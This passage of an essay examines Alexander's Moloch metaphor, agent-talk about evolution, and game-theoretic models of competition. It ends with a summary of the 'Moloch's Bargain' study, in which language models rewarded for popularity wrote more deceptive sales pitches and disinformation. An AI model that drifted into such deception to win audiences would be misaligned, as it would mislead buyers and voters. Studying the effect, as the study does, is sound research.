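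### Four restraints, and what technology does to them

If competition always worked like this, art and kindness would have disappeared long ago. Alexander gives four reasons they haven't and argues that technology threatens all of them.

Spare resources are one limit on competition. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it eat far more than they need, until others arrive and multiply and the surplus is gone. Alexander thinks humanity is now living through a similar period of plenty, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the dream time. While it lasts, people can do things that don't help them compete and still survive.

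Physical limits also help. A slaveholder who gives his slaves no food or sleep gets less work out of them, so past a certain point cruelty is unprofitable. Humans also reproduce slowly, which is one reason spare resources have lasted. Alexander expects technology to remove these limits, through drugs that replace sleep, machines that never need it, and eventually software minds that can copy themselves as long as there is hardware to run on. Such minds could use up the spare resources very quickly.

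Alexander considers a present-day version of the population threat, the Quiverfull movement, and finds it weak. Its members are Christians who try to have as many children as possible. Supporters calculate that if they begin as 2 percent of the population and average eight children while everyone else has two, they will be half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right, but according to one of their own articles, 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, a couple with eight children would add only 1.6 members to the next generation, fewer than the two needed to replace the parents. Software copies that could not change their minds would not lose members this way.

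The third restraint is that competition often rewards people for satisfying others. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to grow coffee that Americans want to drink and offer jobs Ethiopians are willing to take. Alexander emphasises that this can easily break down. If the owner finds a pesticide that raises yields but secretly makes customers sick, he can profit at their expense. If five people apply for every job, he can cut wages, and if a robot can pick the coffee, he doesn't need the workers. Democracy has the same weakness, since better propaganda makes it easier to win votes without governing well.

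Nintil replies that laboratories, governments or customers would find out about the pesticide and sue, although he admits that suing poor farmers in another country would be difficult. This answer is fair when the injured people are customers who can discover the harm. It is weaker when they are neither customers nor workers, as Alexander fears most of humanity would be once machines could do every job better and more cheaply.

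The last restraint is coordination, by which Alexander means enforced agreements. Governments provide it, and so do pupils who shun classmates for cheating. He accepts that the internet makes it easier to organize, but technology also lets people trade in ways that no authority can trace or stop. A superintelligent AI would be more powerful than everyone else combined, so no alliance could restrain it. The people who run governments and other institutions also compete for jobs and status, and can fall into traps of their own.

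This is the least secure part of Alexander's forecast. He shows convincingly that new technology creates new opportunities to give up a value for an advantage, but it also creates new ways to notice and respond when somebody does. His pessimism requires the opportunities to grow faster than the ability to police them, and he supports that with a few examples without trying to measure either. He does not think the outcome is inevitable, since he ends the essay hoping for a superintelligence that shares human values.

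### Why a demon?

Alexander says he uses the name because picturing the system as a person with aims makes it easier to see how far it "isn't an agent". He notes that nobody literally believes a Carthaginian demon causes everything.

He doesn't explain how this is meant to work, but the shock country suggests an answer. People who see so much apparently organized suffering want to know who is responsible. "Moloch" gives them a name, and they can then ask what they would ask about any tyrant, such as what he gains from the shocks, who gives his orders, and whom they would have to overthrow. But nobody gains from the shocks, the citizens enforce the rules on one another, and removing any one of them, even the head of state, would change nothing. With each answer, the reader gives up another assumption about the tyrant and is left with a population whose members all fear one another. Someone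 who had read only the words "coordination failure" might have agreed and still assumed that somebody was benefiting.

An absurd name is useful because hardly anyone will accept a Canaanite god as the final explanation. If Alexander had blamed "the elites", some readers would have believed him and looked no further. Replacing "evolution" with "Azathoth" exposes bad reasoning in much the same way.

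The name can't do this alone, though. Readers have to try the questions, see them fail, and learn the real mechanism instead. Alexander explains that mechanism by repeatedly contrasting what would be easy from "a god's-eye-view" with what someone inside the system can do. A person who picks up the word from a conversation or a podcast may learn about the demon without learning about this contrast.

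Alexander also uses the image of a river, which conveys that nobody is in charge, but Moloch adds the idea of sacrifice. Near the end of the essay, Alexander writes that Moloch always offers the same deal, power in return for whatever you love most. This fits the general rule, since the rats give up art and get food. But the deal is misleading about the reward, because a god who kept his word would leave his worshippers stronger. In a multipolar trap, the first to make the sacrifice gains an advantage, but loses it once everyone else has made the sacrifice too.

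The deal also works against Alexander's stated reason. The contrast is supposed to leave readers with nobody to blame, but a deal involves another party who presumably wants something. Alexander offers no evidence about which impression lasts longer. The Effective Altruism Forum reader who came away thinking that so much is nobody's fault clearly took the intended lesson, but that is one enthusiastic reader. Alexander seems to have liked the demon before he had an argument for it. He says he was always impressed by the picture in Ginsberg's poem of civilization as an individual, with armies for fingers and skyscraper windows for eyes.

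## When is it legitimate to describe a mindless process as an agent?

Darwin had to answer this question within two years of publishing *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. "Selection" was the word for what pigeon and cattle breeders did, and critics complained that it implied someone choosing. Some thought Darwin meant that animals chose how to change, and objected that plants have no will. Others accused him of turning natural selection into "an active power or Deity".

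Darwin replied to objections to the term "natural selection" in the third edition of *On the Origin of Species*, in 1861. He admitted that the term was literally a misnomer. But he pointed out that chemists wrote of the "elective affinities" of the elements, although no acid chooses the base it combines with, and that nobody minded an author who wrote that gravity rules the planets. He thought such metaphors almost necessary for brevity. By "Nature" he meant only the combined action and results of many natural laws, and he expected the objections to fade once readers had some familiarity with the language. Darwin Online's comparison of the editions shows that he changed "misnomer" to the harsher "false term" in 1869 but kept the defence.

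### Wallace tries to remove the chooser

In a letter of 2 July 1866, Alfred Russel Wallace, who had thought of natural selection independently, told Darwin that intelligent people kept failing to see that the process runs by itself. A writer in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* had just argued that natural selection needs an intelligent "chooser" to watch over it and that Darwin had missed this. A review attributed a similar criticism to the French philosopher Paul Janet. Wallace blamed the term "natural selection", the constant comparisons with breeding and Darwin's habit of personifying Nature. He wanted Darwin to use Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest", because nobody could suppose that survival required a chooser. He also thought the phrase was more accurate, since nature mostly exterminates the worst variations rather than picking out the best.

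Wallace overstated his case a little when he complained that Darwin described Nature as "preferring" and as "seeking only the good of the species". The editors of Darwin's letters point out that neither expression is in the *Origin*. Darwin came close when he wrote of natural selection working "only through and for the good of each being". Wallace also admitted that he was "very apt" to personify nature himself.

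Darwin, replying on 5 July, praised Spencer's phrase and promised to use it, but objected that "survival of the fittest" makes a poor subject for a verb. He noticed that Spencer himself kept using "natural selection". He also doubted that any term would make the idea clear to everyone, since people still misunderstood Malthus. In the 1869 edition he added Spencer's phrase to the heading of his chapter on natural selection and in thirteen other places. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, Wallace went through his own copy of the *Origin*, crossing out "natural selection" and pencilling in "survival of the fittest".

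Darwin's point about grammar is underrated. "Natural selection built the eye" summarizes millions of births and deaths in five words by putting "natural selection" where a builder's name would go. The same wording can mislead readers into thinking of selection as a deliberate builder.

Wallace's remedy, the phrase "survival of the fittest", removed the implied chooser but led to a different mistake. People often take "fittest" to mean strongest or healthiest. The philosopher Mary Midgley (1983), in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, adds that "fit" can also mean deserving, which helped Spencer to present the wilder excesses of capitalism as a law of life.

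Darwin's comparison with gravity is weaker than it looks. People who hear that the sun attracts the earth don't conclude that the sun has wishes that might change, because they can predict the earth's motion from Newton's law without relying on the word "attracts". In 1866 nobody had an equation for natural selection, so readers who wanted to know what it would produce had little to reason from except the words used to describe it, which suggested a careful breeder.

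### Can a gene be selfish?

The dispute resumed a century later, when biologists had equations for evolution. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that organisms are survival machines built by genes, and that we understand animal behaviour best by asking what helps genes to get copied. The philosopher J. L. Mackie drew on the book in an article about ethics. Midgley attacked them both in *Gene-juggling* (1979), which begins, "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous".

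Midgley argued that a scientific model is a metaphor from which somebody has carefully removed the parts that don't apply. Biologists speak of mechanisms in the body, for example, but have agreed to leave out the inventor that mechanisms elsewhere have. She thought Dawkins kept relying on the part of his metaphor that he should have removed, the idea of a motive. Genes have no motives, yet only that idea could lead from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish", which she took to be his main claim. When critics objected, he said it was a metaphor and then continued to use it as before.

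Dawkins answered in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) that biologists define selfishness by its effects, not by feelings. An altruistic act raises another's chances of survival and lowers the actor's own, and a selfish act does the opposite. An oak could be altruistic in this sense if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so left light for nearby saplings. A biologist could work out when selection would favour such an oak, perhaps when the saplings were its relatives. Dawkins compared this usage to physicists' description of some particles as having "charm", to which philosophers do not object. He also denied having claimed that people are selfish.

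He also showed how to do without the metaphor. Genes that make mothers look after their young accumulate because they tend to survive in the infants those mothers save, while genes for neglect tend to end up in dead infants. This happens though no gene wants anything. He explained bargains between animals in the same way. Some large fish let smaller fish swim into their mouths to pick off parasites, and don't eat these cleaners afterwards. Because the cleaner keeps to one place, a large fish that spares it can come back to be cleaned again, so selection favours the habit without the fish needing to calculate the benefit.

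In her 1983 reply, Midgley apologised for losing her temper but maintained her objection to Dawkins's use of "selfishness". She argued that physicists can use "charm" because no one could read their sentences in the ordinary sense, whereas most of what Dawkins wrote about selfishness makes sense, and sounds attractively familiar, when the word has its everyday meaning. He defines the word on page 4, after phrases such as "ruthless selfishness" have already suggested a motive. When the subject is human behaviour, the word is applied to what it ordinarily describes.

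Dawkins had the better argument about genes, and much of Midgley's first article attacks a theory of genetic emotions that he did not hold. But she was right to doubt that the definition would hold, because Dawkins himself slipped in the way she described. *The Selfish Gene* urges readers to teach generosity and altruism because "we are born selfish". That doesn't follow from genes being selfish, since selfish genes can build generous parents, as the book explains at length. In the thirtieth-anniversary edition, Dawkins accepted that the remark was misleading and asked readers to delete it mentally.

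### Treating the tree as an agent, or the forest's history

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warned more generally, in his 2009 book on natural selection, that the agential view of evolution is "something of a trap", useful in some contexts but hard for a biologist to stop using. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith on selfish memes* (2013), he describes two kinds of story that people find especially hard to resist. In a paternalist story, a large and benevolent agent intends everything for the best, as in strong versions of the Gaia hypothesis, which treat the earth as a living organism. Yudkowsky's Evolution Fairy also belongs to this kind. In a paranoid story, small hidden agents pursue plans that conflict with ours. Godfrey-Smith's examples are demons, Freud's superego and selfish genes.

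In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2011), a review symposium by Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues on Godfrey-Smith's book, Dennett wrote that he had expected many examples of biologists misled by agent talk and had found none. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith used it himself, for instance in saying that evolving groups of cells have ways of "dealing with this problem". Dennett accepted that people slide easily from pre-Darwinian ideas, through talk of agents, into mistakes about evolution, but he doubted that the talk caused the mistakes.

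Wynne-Edwards's self-restrained animals are at least one plausible candidate for his parade, since they are just what a benevolent manager of nature would arrange. Yet Williams, Hamilton and Maynard Smith developed the gene's point of view partly to correct that error, as Godfrey-Smith himself says, and the gene's point of view also describes a mindless thing as an agent. Agent talk therefore seems unlikely to be simply good or bad for biology. It seems more useful to ask which thing the biologist is treating as the agent.

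The philosopher of science Samir Okasha made this question central to *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). In a review of the book, Wilson describes agential thinking as treating evolved things, usually organisms, as agents that pursue their interests through strategies. *Agential thinking* (Veit 2021) sets out the distinction between treating something that evolution has produced as an agent and treating natural selection itself as one. Okasha allows the first practice under certain conditions, but he thinks biologists should give up the second because it encourages people to see evolution as a directed process that leads to ever fitter organisms.

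Tree height shows why the choice of agent matters. Suppose each tree in a forest of short trees gets 10 points of light, and growing a tall trunk uses up 4. A single tall tree takes an extra 5 points from its neighbours and ends with 11, so tallness spreads. Once every tree is tall, each gets 10 points again but uses 4 on its trunk, leaving 6. A short tree among tall ones would get perhaps 3, so no tree would do better by being short. We correctly predict tall trees if we imagine each tree trying to outdo its neighbours, but we wrongly predict short ones if we imagine selection trying to produce trees that do well.

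Selection sometimes looks as if it were trying to improve things. Suppose one variety of tree resists drought better than another, and its success does not depend on what its neighbours do. As that variety spreads, the average success of the trees rises in every generation. Average success is then an *as-if objective*, a quantity that a process increases step by step, as though someone were trying to maximize it. But once the trees compete for light, selection can lower their average success. A biologist therefore has to know whether a tree's success depends on its neighbours before saying that selection "wants" fitter trees.

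Okasha's main condition for treating an organism as an agent is unity of purpose: its traits must all contribute to one goal. House mice sometimes fail this condition. A normal gene goes to about half of a mouse's offspring, but males with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype pass it to around 90 percent of theirs. Mice with two copies often die before birth or, if male, are sterile. In a mouse that carries the *t* haplotype, one part of the genome gains at the expense of the rest, so it isn't much help to ask what the mouse is trying to achieve, and the haplotype itself is easier to describe as an agent.

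The same condition explains why economists can treat a firm or a household as a single decision maker, as long as there is little conflict inside it. But biologists rarely extend the idea to evolution as a whole. According to an Alignment Forum summary of Okasha's *Concepts of agency in biology* (2023), the as-if agents are typically organisms, sometimes genes or groups, and not the evolutionary process.

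Dennett often writes about Mother Nature, who has reasons, finds solutions and occasionally makes mistakes. He doesn't believe that she exists, but he thinks a trait can have a reason even if nobody ever thought of it, which he calls a free-floating rationale. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the reason is that it will then get all the food. Neither the chick nor natural selection knows this, but a biologist who does understands something true about why cuckoos behave this way. Dennett adds that there is no fact about what Mother Nature had in mind beyond the best interpretation of what selection has done.

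This explains existing traits well but is less help in predicting what selection will do next, as the trees show. Veit's review *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021) begins with the popular picture of "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst, which is roughly what Wallace complained about in 1866. Darwin's hope that familiarity would be enough was too optimistic, at least outside biology.

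### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett's defence of Mother Nature depends on a general account of what people do when they attribute beliefs and desires to anything. He distinguishes three ways of predicting a system, and one of his examples is a chess-playing computer.

From the *physical stance*, we would predict a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits and the laws of physics. This could work in principle but would take an impractical amount of calculation. From the *design stance*, we would read the program and assume the machine runs it correctly. That is much less work, but it fails if the machine is broken. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the program as an opponent who wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and we predict the move a good player would make. If there are thirty legal moves and only one saves the queen, we can predict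 that move fairly confidently without knowing anything about circuits or code.

Each higher stance saves effort by assuming more. Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a chess program assumes that it both works and plays well, so they will mispredict a program that is strangely weak in endgames.

The obvious worry is that the method is too easy to apply. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett considers a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there, so the rational thing for it to do is stay still. Dennett answers that this story gives us no new predictions, because we already knew that furniture stays where people put it. We do learn something by asking what the chess program wants.

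### Counting the bits

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tried to say when such a description picks out something real rather than a convenient fiction. He borrowed from information theory the idea that a random series has no description shorter than a complete list of its contents. If a shorter description exists, the data contain a real pattern, whether or not anybody has noticed it. Dennett allows the shorter description to contain some errors, because he thinks a rough pattern may still be useful for prediction.

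Suppose we watch an animal at a junction with four exits. In each of ten trials, we put food behind one of them at random. Recording which exit the animal takes requires two bits per trial, or 20 bits in all. If the animal always goes to the food, we can replace that record with a statement of its goal. If we were considering eight possible goals, specifying the right one takes three bits, and anyone who knows where the food was can then work out which exits the animal took. The pattern is real by Dennett's standard because the three-bit description is shorter than the 20-bit record.

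Describing the animal by its goal still saves bits if the animal makes a mistake or two. If it goes wrong once, we need about five more bits to say on which trial and where it went, which still leaves a large saving. If it goes wrong five times out of ten, listing the exceptions takes as many bits as the goal saved. Between these extremes, two observers might reasonably prefer different descriptions, one simpler and the other more accurate. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right.

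Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule to turn inputs into outputs, or as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. Each description assigns a probability to the observed behaviour. They then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence, to calculate the probability that the system is an agent. They tried this on the paths of objects moving around a simple grid.

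In the junction example, suppose we treat a description as half as likely for each extra bit it needs, which is a common convention. The goal needs 17 fewer bits than the list of exits, so we should favour it by 2 to the power of 17, or about 131,000 to one. But that figure compares the goal only with a bare list. Describing the animal as a device that turns towards the smell of food would fit equally well and might need just as few bits. And if we had always put the food behind the north exit, "it goes north" would fit every trial and need only two bits, so we'd have no evidence that the animal was hungry, even if it was very hungry.

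These calculations are less objective than they look, because somebody has to choose the possible goals and the language in which to state them. David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such choices are unavoidable. They consider four features that people often regard as essential to agency: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts to what happens. They argue that whether a system has any of these features depends on a frame of reference that the observer supplies.

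Whether a thermostat sets its own target depends on where we draw its boundary. It does if we include the person who turns the dial, but not if we include only the box on the wall. Whether a system has a goal similarly depends on which goals we count. A falling rock maximizes any score that rewards falling, so we can't say it has no goal until we have some way of deciding which goals to take seriously.

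Whether a process is an agent depends on where we say it begins and ends, which goals we consider and what we compare the agent description with. Once we have made those choices, there is a correct answer, just as a passenger's speed has a correct value once we choose to measure it against the train or the track. Anyone who answers the question should state the choices they made.

### Romeo and the iron filings

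Even a short description that has always been accurate may fail as soon as conditions change. William James gave the classic illustration in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet and Romeo moves towards Juliet, and "wants to reach" describes both equally well as long as nothing is in the way. But if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card, whereas Romeo soon finds a way round or over a wall that separates him from Juliet.

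Natural selection behaves more like the filings, as the human retina shows. Someone who had watched eyes improve for millions of years might have said that evolution wanted good eyes, and would have been right until evolution met an obstacle that required planning.

The game-playing AI is a similar case, since "it wants the coin" and "it runs to the right" predicted the same behavior until the experimenters moved the coin. Contraception is another, since it would have surprised an observer who assumed that people wanted as many descendants as possible.

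Zachary Kenton and colleagues apply this lesson in *Discovering Agents* (2022), which proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A single set of observations can't establish whether a system would adapt. Someone has to change the situation, or have good reason to know what would happen if it changed. In the maze, moving the food would be enough.

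A defender of the intentional stance could reply that mechanical descriptions have the same weakness. "It goes north" also fails when the food moves, and no one can test any description under every condition. That's true, but saying that an animal wants food implies more about how it will behave. We expect it to try another route when we block the first, to stop when it is full, and perhaps to accept something else instead. Ten trips to the food provide no evidence for any of this. A listener may still rely on these expectations, even if the speaker didn't mean to imply them.

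### A test with three parts

These arguments suggest a test that an agent description of a mindless process should pass.

1. It must be shorter than the best description of the mechanism that would do the same job.
2. It must predict something that its author did not already know or build into it.
3. It must not add predictions that fail.

Dennett's two requirements rule out treating a lectern as an agent, but they allow the idea that selection wants trees to do well, which is short and often predicts correctly. The third part, a checkable form of Midgley's rule about pruning, rules out that idea.

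To apply the test, one can list what a person with the supposed goal would do in the same situation and compare each item with what the mechanism does. Take the claim that the *t* haplotype in mice wants to spread. A person with that aim would try to get into more than half of the offspring, which the haplotype does. Other genes in the mouse lose by this, so we might expect variants that suppress the haplotype to spread too, and it is useful to look for them. But a person would also hold back before so many mice were dying or sterile that the population was in danger. The *t* haplotype can't, because it increases whenever carriers pass on more copies than its rivals do, whatever happens later.

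So the claim fails as it stands, but it passes if we cut it down to "the haplotype behaves as if trying to increase its share of the next generation". That version is still shorter than an account of sperm and inheritance, and it shouldn't lead anyone to expect foresight. If it were no shorter than that account, there would be no point in describing the haplotype as an agent.

The result can depend on the reader. For biologists in 1866 who already understood the mechanism, Darwin's "natural selection" was a harmless abbreviation. The writer in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* added a chooser who watches over the process, so for him the phrase failed the third part of the test. A writer can define a metaphor narrowly, as Dawkins did, and still not know how much of the excluded meaning readers will infer without experiments to measure it.

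## Does Moloch behave as if it wanted something?

Alexander's story about a polluted lake includes exact numbers, so we can check whether anything in it behaves like a goal. The story comes from his critique of libertarianism, which he later reposted on Slate Star Codex as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). In *Meditations on Moloch*, he calls the story the core of his objection to libertarianism.

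### The lake with a thousand fish farms

A thousand companies each run a fish farm on the same lake. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month, so if nobody treats the waste, nobody makes any money. A filter removes all of one farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. With a filter on every farm, each company earns $700 a month.

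Alexander then has a farmer called Steve switch off his filter. Steve saves $300, loses $1 to his own pollution and earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. The others notice and copy him. By the time 400 filters are off, Steve earns $600, less than he did when everybody had a filter, so he asks the others to sign a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the pact fails as others copy him.

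Let *k* be the number of farms without a working filter. A farm without one earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month, and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*. A farmer who switches off a filter goes from 700 − *k* to 1,000 − (*k* + 1), a gain of $299 however many others have already done it. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. The total profit on the lake is therefore 700,000 − 700*k* dollars a month, which falls by $700 with each filter switched off.

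| Filters off (*k*) | Farm without a filter earns | Farm with a filter earns | Total profit | 299*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 | 299 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 | 119,600 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 | 299,000 |

The last column is an as-if objective, since every farmer who switches off a filter raises it by 299. It reaches its maximum when total profit reaches zero. It is the sum of what each farmer gained at the moment of switching, and excludes the $999 of damage each one did to the neighbours.

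### Games with a quantity that always rises

Economists call a game a *potential game* if there is a single quantity, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a participant's payoff whenever that participant alone changes its choice. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory in *Potential Games* (1996). If participants change their choices one at a time, and only when they gain by it, the potential rises with every change. In a game with finitely many outcomes it can't rise forever, so the changes must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium.

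The race between Alder and Birch is also a potential game. The potential can be set at 0 when both companies are careful. Either company gains 2 by switching to haste, so the potential rises to 2 when one is hasty. The other then gains 1 by following, so the potential rises to 3 when both are hasty. Over the same two steps, their combined payoff falls from 6 to 5 and then to 2.

A potential may be a quantity that no one would think of wanting, even though in both examples it is highest where the participants do worst and so resembles a wish of Moloch's. Suppose ten drivers choose between a main road that always takes 10 minutes and a shortcut that takes one minute for each car using it. Drivers keep moving to the shortcut until nine are on it, because even the ninth saves a minute. Their travel times then total 91 minutes, compared with 75 if five cars took each route.

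The traffic does minimize a sum, which counts the first car on the shortcut as 1 minute, the second as 2 and so on, and adds 10 for each car on the main road. The sum is 65 when the drivers split evenly and 55, its minimum, when nine take the shortcut. Its only use is to predict how many drivers will end up on each road, and it doesn't measure their time or their annoyance.

The same puzzle arises in industries with a few large firms. *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (Slade 1994) starts from two simpler cases: a monopolist maximizes its own profit, and a competitive market behaves as if someone were maximizing social welfare. The fish farms are an exception to the second case, because no farm pays for the harm its waste does to the others. Slade derived the conditions under which a few self-interested firms also behave as if one agent were maximizing a "fictitious" objective. When those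 conditions hold, an observer who sees only where the firms end up cannot tell whether one agent or several made the decisions. Slade also showed that equilibria that don't maximize this objective are generally unstable, so a small disturbance would tend to move the firms away from them.

On the lake, the objective depends on who owns the farms. If a company owns *n* of them, switching off one filter saves it $300 and costs it $1 at each of its *n* farms, so it gains 300 − *n* dollars. With a thousand separate owners, *n* is 1 and the gain is the $299 that tempted Steve. With a single owner, the gain is −$700, which equals the change in total profit, so the filters stay on. Three companies with about 333 farms each would also lose money by switching off a filter, so they would keep the water clean without a monopoly or a pact.

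Nintil complains that people who think of markets as a jungle overlook how often rivals combine. He quotes an insider's account of PayPal, in which its staff worked hundred-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com until the two companies merged in 2000, though he admits the story may be idealised. The lake model gives his point some support, but it leaves out the drawbacks of mergers. For example, three fish companies that can keep the water clean can also push up the price of fish.

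### A cheaper filter

Suppose there are a thousand owners again, but someone invents a filter that costs only 90 cents a month. A farmer who switches it off now saves 90 cents and loses $1 to the farm's own waste. Every farmer therefore runs a filter for purely selfish reasons, without any agreement, and earns $999.10 a month.

If a filter costs *c* dollars, switching it off brings a gain of *c* − 1 dollars, so the as-if objective is (*c* − 1)*k*, where *k* is the number of filters switched off. This is highest with every filter off if *c* is above 1, and with every filter on if *c* is below 1. Someone who thinks Moloch wants the lake dirty will therefore predict the outcome correctly at $300 but not at 90 cents, while the formula gives the correct outcome at both prices.

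Attributing a hostile wish to Moloch fails the test that Dennett's work suggested, because it adds a false prediction. The formula avoids this mistake, but for the lake it is hardly shorter than saying that each farmer does whatever saves money. It would be more useful in a city with thousands of drivers and hundreds of roads, where finding the lowest value of one sum is much easier than following every driver.

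The farmers as a group would benefit from any filter that costs less than $1,000 a month, the total damage done by one farm's waste. Between $1 and $1,000, each farmer's interest therefore conflicts with the group's. Above $1,000, even a single owner of the whole lake would leave the waste untreated, and below $1, every farmer would treat it. If Moloch wanted dirty water, it would have no reason to let the farmers clean the lake once filters cost less than $1.

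A charge on pollution works as well as a cheaper filter. If a regulator collects more than $299 a month from every farm without a filter, all the farmers will install one. If the charge is $999, the harm each farm does to the others, a farmer who switches off a filter loses $700 (999 − 299), the same amount the lake's farms lose in total, not counting the charge. Farmers who pursue their own profit, which had reduced the total to zero, then maximize the total as well. Economists associate this remedy with Arthur Pigou, who discussed it in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920).

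Someone who wanted the lake dirty would fight the regulator or look for another way to pollute it. Once there is a charge for polluting, the process on the lake just runs the other way, toward clean water. When a real industry resists a charge, the companies resisting it are those that expect to lose by it. The farmers on this lake would all be better off under the charge, earning $700 a month instead of nothing, though each would most like to be exempt.

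The farmers can also see where they are heading, as Steve does when he proposes his pact. Nintil emphasizes this when he objects to Alexander's comparison of markets with evolution. He points out that evolution would do nothing about an approaching meteorite, but people could notice it and act.

Steve could have designed a better pact. If *m* farms run filters in an otherwise dirty lake, each of them gains *m* dollars from the cleaner water and pays $300, so any group of more than 300 farms is better off filtering. Suppose 301 farms agree that if one leaves, they will all switch off. Each member earns only $1 a month by staying and, once the others have reacted, nothing by leaving, while each of the 699 outsiders earns $301. A contract that binds nobody until all thousand have signed would do better, because Mike could no longer hold out for $999. If he refused, everyone would earn nothing,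 including him. He might still sign and then secretly turn off his filter, so the farmers would need a way to check.

### Competition that goes round in circles

Some games have no potential. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins $1 from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins $1 from Ann if they differ. Suppose both show heads. Bob gains $2 by switching to tails, because he wins $1 instead of losing $1. Ann then gains $2 by switching to tails, Bob gains $2 by switching back to heads, and Ann gains $2 by doing the same. Both coins now show heads again. A potential would have to rise by 2 with each of these four switches and still end at its starting value, which is impossible.

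A fox deciding where to hunt and a rabbit deciding where to feed are in roughly this position, as are a fashion label that wants to look different from its imitators and the imitators who want to look like it. We can explain what each one wants, but no single goal describes what the two sides do together. If Moloch is supposed to personify the goal of such a contest, he has no particular goal.

Even when a potential exists, the process may settle well below the potential's highest value. Suppose two companies use an old technical standard and earn 1 each. They would earn 3 each if both adopted a new standard, but 0 if they used different ones. The potential here equals what each company earns. Neither company gains by switching alone, so both keep the old standard and the potential stays at 1 instead of 3. Anyone who cared about the potential would have switched both companies at once. Natural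 selection leaves the human retina the wrong way round for much the same reason.

### Does selection raise average fitness?

Selection raises average fitness when an organism's success doesn't depend on its neighbours, as with the drought-resistant trees. Suppose half the plants in a field leave 1 surviving offspring each and the other half leave 1.2, for an average of 1.1. In the next generation, the better variety makes up about 54.5 percent of the field, and the average rises to about 1.109.

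As long as every variety has a fixed fitness and breeds true, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average, here 0.01 divided by 1.1. A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls, and it stops rising only when the plants no longer differ in fitness. In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher published a related result, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection.

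The calculation breaks down when success depends on what others do, as it did in the industry of careful and hasty firms. With a share *p* of careful firms, or cooperators, and the rest defectors, the average payoff there is

*p* × 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*p*) = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

The average payoff falls steadily from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. Defectors always earn more than cooperators, so if each type multiplies in proportion to its payoff, selection lowers the average all the way to 1.

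We can see why by following one round. Suppose half the population cooperates. Cooperators average 1.5, defectors average 3 and the population averages 2.25. After they reproduce, only a third are cooperators. If each type still earned as much as before, the average would have risen by 0.25 to 2.5, because more of the population now belongs to the more successful type. Fisher's reasoning leads us to expect this gain. But everyone now meets more defectors, so cooperators get only 1 and defectors about 2.33. This makes the real average about 1.89, which is 0.61 lower than if earnings had stayed the same.

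People who expect evolution to improve a species usually count a trait's benefit to the animal that has it and overlook the harm to others. That harm is often large when the trait helps the animal mainly by hurting its neighbours, as aggression did for Muir's hens. Selection does increase the share of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, but calling that its aim tells us only that defectors leave more copies.

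### Moloch's Bargain in the laboratory

In the lake and the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs guarantee that competition does damage. In *Moloch's Bargain*, by contrast, El and Zou rewarded two language models only for popularity. The abstract reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent increase in social media engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation.

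The two models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small enough to train on a single processor. El and Zou gave them real material to write about: Amazon product descriptions, biographies of congressional candidates, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each of the three tasks used 1,024 items for training and a different 1,024 for testing. A model wrote two messages about each training item, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini chose between them while playing audience members, each of whom had a short biography. These audience members included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

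El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The losing message goes unused. In *text feedback*, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments on both messages, which is meant to help it learn which parts of a pitch worked, something it can't learn from votes alone.

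A larger model, gpt-4o, then checked each test message for misbehaviour by answering a fixed question about it. For disinformation, the question was whether the message contained any number or quantitative claim that was not in the source. This catches a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would also catch a correct figure from somewhere else and miss a lie without numbers. The question about sales pitches was broader and covered unfair or deceptive practices. One trained model, for instance, advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou compared 100 of gpt-4o's answers with their own judgement and mostly agreed with them, though gpt-4o was less reliable on messages that encouraged dangerous behaviour.

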